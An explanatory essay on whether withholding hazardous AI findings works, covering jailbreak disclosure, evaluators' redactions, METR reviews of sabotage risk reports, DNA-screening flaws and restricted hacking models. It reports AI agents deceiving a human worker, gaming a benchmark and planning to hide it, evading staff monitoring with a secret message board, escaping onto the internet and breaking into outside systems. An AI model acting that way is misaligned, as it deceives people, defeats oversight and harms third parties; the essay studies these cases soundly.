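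Kuszmar says that the reported examples still worked and that the simplest list of banned phrases would have caught them. If he is right, this was worse than a partial fix, which would at least have blocked those examples. But this is his account alone, and "resolved" might mean only that Anthropic had closed the report. His account also seems hard to reconcile with Barton-Cooper's tests, in which Anthropic's newer models resisted every attempt. The choice of subject may explain the difference. Kuszmar's jailbreaks had produced instructions for making firebombs and illegal drugs as well as advice on enriching uranium, and Anthropic may guard against the first two less closely than against weapons of mass destruction.

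Researchers who expect no answer have less reason to report jailbreaks privately, and Pliny has usually not done so. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, along with a $500,000 challenge for reporting new risks in them. Pliny published a jailbreak on X within about a day instead of submitting it, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Waiting would have done little good, because OpenAI could not patch copies of the models that people had already downloaded.

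In July 2026, Pliny, who habitually publishes jailbreaks, instead announced a delay before publishing one that he claimed was universal. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed receiving the prompt or fixing the weakness, and nobody appears to have tested his claim independently. The announcement suggests that even he considers some jailbreaks too dangerous to post at once. By making it, he also told other jailbreakers that there was something to look for.

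Confusion about what counts as a serious jailbreak can also do damage. Anthropic had learned this a month earlier, when a private report about its model Fable 5 reached the US government.

### The cases compared

| Finding | When developers heard | What came out | How far the fix went | What others found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, automated jailbreaks | Before publication in July 2023 | Everything, including code | Published examples only | The authors soon had thousands more |
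| Nasr and colleagues, training data | August 2023 | Everything, in November 2023 | Reported prompts only | Dropbox engineers reported a variant in January 2024 |
| Anthropic, long prompts | Rivals heard before April 2024 | The method, in April 2024 | Most attempts in one Anthropic test; unknown for rivals | Another team had published a weaker version in October 2023 |
| Carlini and colleagues, model internals | Before publication in March 2024 | Everything except one number | Made the attack harder | Finlayson and colleagues estimated the number three days later |
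| Bisconti and colleagues, poetry | Before publication in November 2025 | The idea, without the poems | Unknown | No clear independent replication |
| Barton-Cooper, universal jailbreak | From September 2025 | Results without the prompt, in 2026 | Varied from complete resistance to none | Pliny published a similar jailbreak, probably at least three months after the discovery |
| Kuszmar, Inception | Date of report to Anthropic unknown | A general description, in April 2025 | By his account, not even the reported prompts | Unknown |
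| Pliny, claimed universal jailbreak | Unknown | Announcement of a delay, in July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

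## What have evaluators kept back about dangerous capabilities, and did it hold?

A jailbreak matters only if the model can do something harmful once its refusals are gone. Evaluators measure what models can do, usually by giving them hard tasks and recording how far they get. They have withheld the software they used, the names of the models, their test questions and parts of their reports, sometimes to avoid helping attackers and sometimes to stay on good terms with companies. Almost none of this seems to have leaked. Incidents have been harder to hide. In 2026 OpenAI chose not to announce misbehaviour by its agents, but outsiders discovered it from traces the agents had left on a public website.

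### The software around GPT-4

In early 2023 ARC Evals, a small team that later became METR, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could make money, copy themselves to new computers and avoid being shut down. A language model only produces text, so the team wrote software that turned the text into actions.

OpenAI described the tests in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model on 14 March. The report listed some of the tasks and concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. It also described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA. A footnote outlined the software as a simple loop that let GPT-4 run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. OpenAI did not publish the code or the team's prompts.

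Sixteen days later, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in the same kind of loop. A similar project, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April. Richards told ARC Evals that OpenAI's description of the tests had inspired him. Withholding the code didn't stop him, because a short description was enough for him to write his own. This is an unusually well-documented example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

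ARC Evals thought that someone would soon have built a similar program anyway. It pointed to LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, whose developers had started earlier and independently. The dates don't establish whether ARC Evals was right, because OpenAI released GPT-4 and the description together. The 16 days may just be how long it took to build an agent once a good enough model was available.

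In August 2023 the team published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. It covers four agents and twelve tasks, which range from finding information in a set of files to carrying out a complete phishing attack, with the experimenters playing the victim. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The first version left out the agents' code, the transcripts and detailed discussion of what the agents did well or badly. A later version added prompts and transcripts but still withheld the code.

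ARC Evals explained in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that it was cautious because full details of its methods could make it easier to develop harmful capabilities. The committee's role was to advise on the team's riskiest decisions. It had no legal power over the team but could criticise it publicly.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to start the team, wanted it to share much more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that the people pushing AI forward fastest already had a good sense of what models could do, so published test results mostly inform everyone else, including governments. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He also doubted that secrecy could hold back simple ideas for long. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several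 people had independently discovered that it did better when it reasoned step by step.

Christiano was probably right about the agents' code. The agents were weak, and anyone who wanted a better one could join a public project. The paper warned that its results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since better software or further training might improve the same model's performance. Withholding the transcripts meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether an agent had failed because the model was incapable or because the software around it was poor.

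### Five colours instead of names

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results in May 2024. It had tested five models from major developers, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI (2024) found that they answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. It also tried simple jailbreaks on every model except Yellow, and each of the other four complied with almost every harmful request at least once within five attempts. Green complied with up to 28% of one private set of harmful requests without any jailbreak.

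AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but its public results identified the models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether AISI had tested the latest versions. No key matching the colours to the models seems to have been published since.

The colour pseudonyms did little to protect the public. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, all five models were already publicly available, and the jailbreaks used only the access any customer had. An attacker could have tried several models in an afternoon. The pseudonyms mostly protected the developers' reputations. They also hid which model complied with more than a quarter of harmful requests without a jailbreak, which a school choosing a chatbot would have wanted to know. AISI may still have had a good reason for using them,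 because it had no legal power to demand access to unreleased models and needed the companies' cooperation.

AISI has since become more open. In late 2025, it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mostly with government and AI companies. The trends report drew on tests of more than 30 models but pooled most of the results. In its comparison of two unnamed leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one.

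AISI has published separate posts about named models in 2026. In one, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

Naming models in capability results but not in comparisons of safeguards makes some sense. Governments and customers can use capability scores to decide what to prepare for, and an attacker could learn much the same by using the model. Naming the system with weaker safeguards, however, helps attackers choose a target. Customers need that name too, so the better policy is to withhold it only until the developer has had time to respond. AISI's jailbreak team already does roughly this when it names the OpenAI and Anthropic systems it helped to fix.

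### Why evaluators hide their questions

Some test questions are hazardous because a good question shows an attacker what to look for and a model answer supplies it. AISI keeps a private set of requests for information people are unlikely to need for any harmless purpose, and the makers of biological test sets are similarly careful.

The other reason for secrecy, which applies even to harmless questions, is that AI companies train their models on text from the web, so a model may have seen a published test and its answers. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the questions and can work out 40% of the rest. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, and look much more capable than it is. In a test of refusals, the error makes a model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the published requests may refuse those and still answer similar ones.

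In 2024, AISI tested models on 95 public hacking challenges designed for students and ten private ones written by its own experts. The models did about as well on the private challenges, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorised the public solutions. With only ten private challenges, though, the comparison could have detected only a large effect from memorisation.

An evaluator who keeps questions off the web but tests a model on the developer's computers still has to send the developer every question and rely on the developer not to train on them.

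By July 2026, evaluators also had to keep secrets from the models they were testing. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges in which an agent proves it has succeeded by producing a secret code. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents worked out within hours how ExploitGym generated these codes, which gave them the answer to every challenge.

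Many of the agents had received challenges that were impossible to solve as intended. They had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scoring system would check how they obtained the codes, so they looked for a way to disguise this. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents' search for clues about the scoring led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hiding the answers is therefore no longer enough, because a capable agent can use a public description of how a test works to plan its cheating, even if the description is wrong about the details.

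### Letting an outsider read the uncut version

When a company redacts its own safety report, readers can't tell whether it removed something dangerous or something embarrassing. In 2025 Anthropic tried letting an outside group, METR, read both the redacted and unredacted versions of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. METR published its opinion of both their argument and the redactions. It did much the same in 2026 for a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

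The table summarises the answers in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| What METR asked | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic cut? | Fairly small details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
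| Did the stated reasons fit? | Yes | Mostly, but METR would have added "operational security" to one |
| Was the balance with transparency reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
| Did the cuts affect METR's conclusions? | Only those about differences between models | Not much |

Anthropic attributed four of the five cuts in the 2026 report to "intellectual property protection" and one to public safety. Protecting its work from competitors is a legitimate reason to withhold material, and Anthropic stated it openly, but it means that a blacked-out passage in a safety report doesn't necessarily hide something dangerous.

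The review also changed what the public learned. In 2025, METR thought the cuts hid evidence readers needed about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, so it asked for a summary. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, but Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret. The report also added some detail on how Opus 4.1 differed.

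This answers much of the worry about embarrassment. METR, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, read the hidden passages, found that they matched their labels and reported that they made little difference. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic, disputing the strength of its evidence on several points, and was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad intentions from Anthropic's tests. METR (2026) added that it was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could check.

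But a company can also leave an awkward fact out of its report altogether, without redacting anything. In private correspondence, METR learned that Anthropic's tests of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems. It also learned that an automated check of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Neither fact was in Anthropic's report or among its five redactions. METR published both in its review, but it didn't examine whether Anthropic should have published everything else it had shared privately. The problems with the hidden-task tests made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the other experiments.

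### What may a company legally cut?

Governments have begun to regulate these redactions. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

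Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where these are needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safety or security measures less effective if published, but the EU's AI Office gets the full documents.

Neither the European code nor the Californian law allows a company to cut something because it is embarrassing. But a bad test result can drive customers away, so a company could try to call the result commercially sensitive. This would be easier under the European code. One of the passages that Anthropic cut from its Opus 4.6 report for "intellectual property protection" contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity would be enough under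 the European code, but under the Californian law the passage would have to count as a trade secret.

Neither text requires an independent reviewer to compare the two versions and publish a verdict the way METR did. California's five-year rule at least lets an investigator make the comparison later.

### Incidents that surfaced late

Test results describe what a model might do. In 2026, the public got more direct evidence from OpenAI's agents, but much of it arrived months late.

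| What OpenAI's agents did | When | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a secret message board inside OpenAI and got out onto the internet | May and June | By August, from OpenAI |
| Breached an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government heard in September |
| Took over a German wiki | From mid-May | Early September, from independent researchers |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July | Detailed reports on 26 August |

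Some of this delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff didn't notice the message board for weeks, and that agents got out again, undetected, two days after staff had cleaned up the first breakout. The time between an incident and its announcement therefore depends partly on how well the company monitors its agents.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, and gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. The researchers published their findings about six weeks after the attack.

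According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), OpenAI's report, released the same day, revealed many details for the first time. Six weeks seems reasonable for a case this complicated, especially since the basic facts were already public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

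METR had less freedom here than the reviews of Anthropic's reports might suggest. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. METR negotiated a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and when it removed part of one agent's name. METR admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. The admission makes the report more credible, but it shows why an investigator who depends on a company's invitation isn't fully independent.

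OpenAI handled the German wiki very differently. Its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to the site, a programming forum. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found the edits and published them. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

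That explanation doesn't mention any danger from disclosure, and it is hard to see what the danger would have been, since the edits were on a public website. The delay mainly spared OpenAI another bad story while it was dealing with the last one. It also kept people from looking for similar traces elsewhere. Within about a week of the first discovery, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data.

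By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The delay in disclosing the Medicare breach is the hardest to defend. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the breach happened in June and the government learned of it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

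Under coordinated disclosure, OpenAI should have told the Australian government first, because the government could fix the vulnerability and check what the agents had accessed. If OpenAI knew about the breach and delayed telling the government, the delay left the portal exposed and protected only OpenAI. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, the failure was in its monitoring rather than its disclosure.

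CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reported that OpenAI has since argued that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such incidents. It does lack them, but computer security has long had a rule that the victim should be told, which is the simplest part of the problem. Deciding how soon to tell everyone else is harder. METR wants independent investigators to trace an incident to its causes in training, which it admits could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, METR suggests that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

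Better standards would also make companies easier to compare. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the most candid company may look the most dangerous. Companies shared two more incidents anonymously, which removes that risk but also prevents customers from finding out whose agents were responsible.

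## Has withholding worked better in biology and chemistry?

The best-documented success of withholding comes from biology. In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could help dangerous DNA orders get past manufacturers' screening software. They said nothing publicly for more than a year while companies fixed the software, and nobody seems to have leaked or published the weakness in that time. Other attempts have achieved less. A 2022 chemistry study withheld its most dangerous results, but no defender was waiting to use them. Developers have also left hazardous data out of open-weight biological models, but outsiders have partly restored what was missing.

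### 40,000 molecules in six hours

Drug companies use AI to propose new molecules and to predict which ones would be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical weapons asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, how people might misuse such tools. The company's researchers used their own model to look for toxic molecules, and it generated about 40,000 in under six hours. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

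They did not publish the molecules or the altered model, and they did not make any of the molecules in a laboratory. Two of the four authors, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of the Swiss laboratory, were outside arms control specialists.

One can object that Urbina and colleagues should not have published at all, because the idea was the main hazard and the paper spread it. They partly conceded this, writing that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They defended publishing on the grounds that people in their field, themselves included, had hardly thought about misuse.

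That seems a reasonable tradeoff. A computer-generated list of molecules is far from a weapon, since the predictions may be wrong and somebody would still have to make the substance. Withholding the list also did little harm to other researchers' work, because they could understand the warning without it. But the study had not exposed a flaw in any particular defence, so the secrecy did not give anyone time to prepare a fix. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the paper, but this is only weak evidence that the redaction worked, because chemical attacks are rare anyway.

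### A flaw in DNA screening

The Microsoft case did involve a particular defence, the screening of DNA orders. A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. These companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences.

While preparing an example for a workshop, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could rewrite a well-known toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it, although the new version might still work. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of these rewritten versions, and nearly all got through.

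According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council read the paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it. Horvitz then consulted Microsoft's security staff and copied their procedure for unpatched software flaws, in which a small group works in private until there is a fix.

The group's rule, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, was that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix at RTX BBN Technologies, a maker of screening software, compared such people to someone already inside a room and saw "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The rule makes sense because telling such people gives them little new ability and may gain their help.

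| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft finds the weakness, and the major screening tools get a first patch within a week or two |
| July 2024 | The team gives the details and the fix to an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a first version of its paper, with much of the data left out |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full paper, and researchers can apply for the withheld data |
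| July 2026 | The team publishes a harder test of the patched software |

The team knew only that the first patch caught versions of one toxin, so it rewrote 71 more proteins and tested whether the software could catch those too. Few people who report a jailbreak get to check whether a fix works beyond their own examples. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the private work took ten months, so the lasting fix took far longer than the first patch.

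Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that the patches greatly improved detection of the rewritten proteins most likely to work. Before the patches, detection had varied widely between tools, and some had flagged almost none of these proteins. The team relied on computer predictions alone to judge which proteins were likely to work, because making toxins to test them would have been dangerous.

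A later laboratory study tested the same approach on harmless proteins. Its results suggested that the AI tools might not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. The weakness may therefore have been less dangerous in practice than it looked in 2023, but nobody knew that at the time, and the first patch had taken only a week or two of work.

### Did the patches last?

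The Microsoft team repeated its test, and few researchers who reported jailbreaks have done so as thoroughly. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on a harder version of the original problem. Two coped without changes and exceeded the standard in the US government's screening framework. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones. Upgraded versions of both did better.

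The tools still differed on the hardest material that the US framework expected them to handle by October 2026, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A DNA company that chose its software by how well it catches ordinary threats could end up with a tool that is weaker against AI-designed ones.

The patched software still looks for resemblance to known threats, so even with more patches it would miss a harmful protein that resembled none of them. Wittmann and colleagues thought current AI tools were largely incapable of designing one. They wanted new software that predicts what a protein does, but as of July 2026 none was ready for use. The private work gave DNA companies protection for an unknown number of years, and that protection will probably weaken as design tools improve.

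### Two years of deciding what to publish

Fixing the software took less time than deciding how to publish the paper. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team drafted the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Part of that time overlapped with the work on the fix, but the industry group had the fix in July 2024, 15 months before the *Science* paper came out.

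At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans, a co-author who runs biosecurity at Twist, explained one reason for the delay. Reviewers disagreed widely about the danger, and authors kept removing material until everyone was satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers had the most influence (the heckler's veto described earlier). The reviewers couldn't settle their disagreements with evidence because nobody could safely make and test the proteins.

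EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, had an easier time with its outside reviewers. It asked them to consider concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, and they agreed fairly readily. This approach may help avoid deadlock, but it could also lead reviewers to overlook a danger that is a few years off.

Peer reviewers at *Science* pressed for some of the sensitive details that the authors had left out, and the final paper contains much more than the December 2024 version. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author, said that specialists found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it included data. Many of those warnings probably lacked data because their writers feared creating an information hazard, and this made a real risk harder to believe.

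The long delay doesn't seem to have led to a leak or a rival publication. By the formula given earlier, a finding that others make every three months on average would have less than a 1% chance of staying private for the 14 months before the first version appeared. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, the high figure for software flaws, the chance would be 77%. This one case therefore suggests a rate closer to that for software flaws than for jailbreaks. But an attacker who found the weakness would have kept quiet, so the true rate could be higher.

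Few people were looking, at least among those who publish. Alexanian said that her weekly search alerts brought in dozens of papers on AI and biology, but that she saw one applying AI biology tools to biosecurity only once or twice a year. Jailbreaking attracts far more people, partly because anyone with access to a chatbot can try it.

### A custodian for the data

The team still had to decide what to do with the material it had left out. It gave that material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva where Alexanian is a technical lead. The authors asked of each item whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier than it already was. They released whatever passed this test and sorted the rest into three tiers:

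- the rewritten sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software had caught
- the code that produced them

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The committee aims to approve most applicants who have a legitimate reason, and it gives those it rejects an explanation so that they can challenge the decision.

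The arrangement also covers who will look after the withheld material in 20 years, which most decisions to withhold don't address. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Under the rules, IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication, apparently the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed graded access for an information hazard.

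It is much harder to say how well the scheme has worked. IBBIS doesn't appear to have published how many people have applied, how many it turned down or how long applicants waited. The data from the 2026 retest went under the same controls, so the scheme was still in use, but this doesn't show that outsiders benefit. The twelve people who wrote the *Science* paper also wrote the retest, with one newcomer. It would be much stronger evidence if an independent group used the data to build or test better screening software.

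IBBIS isn't entirely independent either, since one of its staff co-wrote the paper and Microsoft pays for the scheme. That matters less than it would for a company's safety report, because the paper describes a flaw in other companies' software and Microsoft has no obvious reason to hide the details. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would still help outsiders check whether the committee is as open to requests as it intends to be.

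### Leaving the data out of the model

Some developers of biological AI try to avoid the need for withholding by excluding dangerous material from the training data. Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from a vast range of living things, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale similarly removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model, ESM3.

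Two groups then tested whether further training could restore the abilities Evo 2 lacked. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that it could to some degree. Their altered model scored 0.6 on one hazardous prediction task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the recovered ability was weak. They redacted parts of their method and offered the code only on reasonable request.

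Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* was more pessimistic. Its researchers restored a filtered ability in less than an hour on a single chip, and they found signs that the model still had some of the knowledge despite the filtering. But both groups tested how well the model predicts the properties of viruses, and somewhat better predictions are still far from enough to make a weapon.

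In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* found that filtering protein models' training data removes the targeted ability with little damage to other abilities, but the effect may not last through further training. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason their weights are safe to release. This result weakens that argument, though filtering often takes much more computing to undo than safeguards added after training.

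Filtering is fragile here because it withholds data from the model but not from people. Viral genomes are in public databases, and anyone with the weights can train the model on them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding data slows or deters attackers without blocking them. Retraining a model has historically taken time and skill, but AI agents can now do more of that work.

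Withholding can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale acknowledged that ESM3 became worse at some tasks involving viruses, which made it less useful to people developing vaccines. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can make exceptions for such users. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, for example, lets scientists apply to work with restricted sequences on its platform, with a wait of up to 30 days. The developer of an open-weight model can't make exceptions for vaccine researchers after release, so it has to choose one level of ability for all users.

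Excluding data would protect much more if the data weren't already public. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years, with stricter conditions for riskier data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) also proposes rules for new data, on the grounds that computing and coding skill are now too widely available to control. Both proposals avoid the problem Ebright saw in the bird flu case, where officials acted too late, but they do little about Evo 2, because the data left out of its training is already public.

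### Why DNA screening was easier to fix than jailbreaks

| | DNA-order screening | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Filtered open-weight biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | A few makers of screening software | The developer of each affected model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Did a fix reach beyond the reported examples? | Yes, in the team's tests | Sometimes, mostly since 2025 | No fix available |
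| Who keeps the withheld material? | A nonprofit with permanent funding | Usually the finder or the developer | Nobody, since the data is public |
| What stands between the knowledge and harm? | Somebody has to make the protein | Depends on the request | Somebody has to make the virus |

Only a handful of companies build the leading AI models too, so the number of defenders explains less of the difference than one might expect. The DNA companies had a better way to cooperate through their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which Diggans chairs. It has brought competitors together to agree on screening practices since 2010. The Microsoft team could alert more than 40 companies and organisations and give them the fix all at once, while Barton-Cooper had to report his jailbreak to one developer after another.

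It also helped that the warning came from Microsoft. Horvitz contacted the chief executive of Twist, who quickly put him in touch with Diggans. By contrast, Barton-Cooper's report to xAI received an automated reply. An unknown researcher with the same DNA finding might have waited much longer, which is a good reason to have a body that accepts such reports from anyone. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help AI developers give the people who need to respond a warning before a paper comes out.

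The defenders could intervene at the physical step. As Alexanian pointed out, no biological threat can do harm until somebody produces it, so a check at production can stop an attack even if the design is already public. Someone who jailbreaks a model for advice on biological weapons still has to produce the weapon, whereas someone who jailbreaks it to write hacking software can use the output immediately.

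But this safeguard works only when manufacturers screen their orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that screening in the United States has been largely voluntary for decades, with no binding way to enforce it, and that the government has recently begun to change this. Laboratories can also make DNA on their own equipment without placing an order. US policy encourages makers of this equipment to vet their customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

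Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents, specialised biological models and automated laboratories are starting to work together, which could also make it easier for less experienced people to turn a design into a physical product. AI agents may weaken managed access too, if they can rebuild a restricted tool from the paper that describes it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test that AISI and SecureBio built to measure this ability. IBBIS's top tier would be the first to lose its value if agents became good at this, because it consists of code.

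## How long did restricting Claude Mythos keep its abilities scarce?

Making a hacking program involves no step like a DNA order that defenders can screen. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, only to selected defenders. How long this kept the model's abilities scarce depends on the ability. Small, cheap models could already find some of the same flaws, at least with help. The ability to turn flaws into complete attacks probably stayed scarce for several months. During that time, large companies fixed many flaws in their own software, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software fell behind.

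### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, a plan for sharing it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon to people who would use them less carefully, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

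Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own programs and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage and promised a public report within 90 days. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet security requirements first, and for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

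Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the restriction. According to a leaked draft of the announcement, the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

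### Proof without the details

For each unfixed flaw, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint, as had been suggested earlier for MIRI's secret research. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the full description of the flaw, and changing even one character of the description would change the code. When the waiting period ends, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can check that it produces the same code.

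Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what the public ledger shows at each stage. Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only the code and a date. After Anthropic tells them, the ledger adds the flaw's severity. The name of the affected software appears only when the waiting period ends. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

A matching code proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the code, but not that the flaw is real. The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the code first appeared in public. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders never learn what it was. Even so, the ledger is better than an unsupported claim to have found thousands of flaws, and few people who have withheld AI findings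 have offered anything like it.

### What leaked

News of the model leaked twelve days early. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement among close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search. Anthropic blamed human error. The draft named the model, described it as far ahead of any other in hacking ability and set out the plan to give defenders a head start. The leak probably did little harm, because the draft didn't explain how to build such a model and Anthropic was about to announce most of this anyway.

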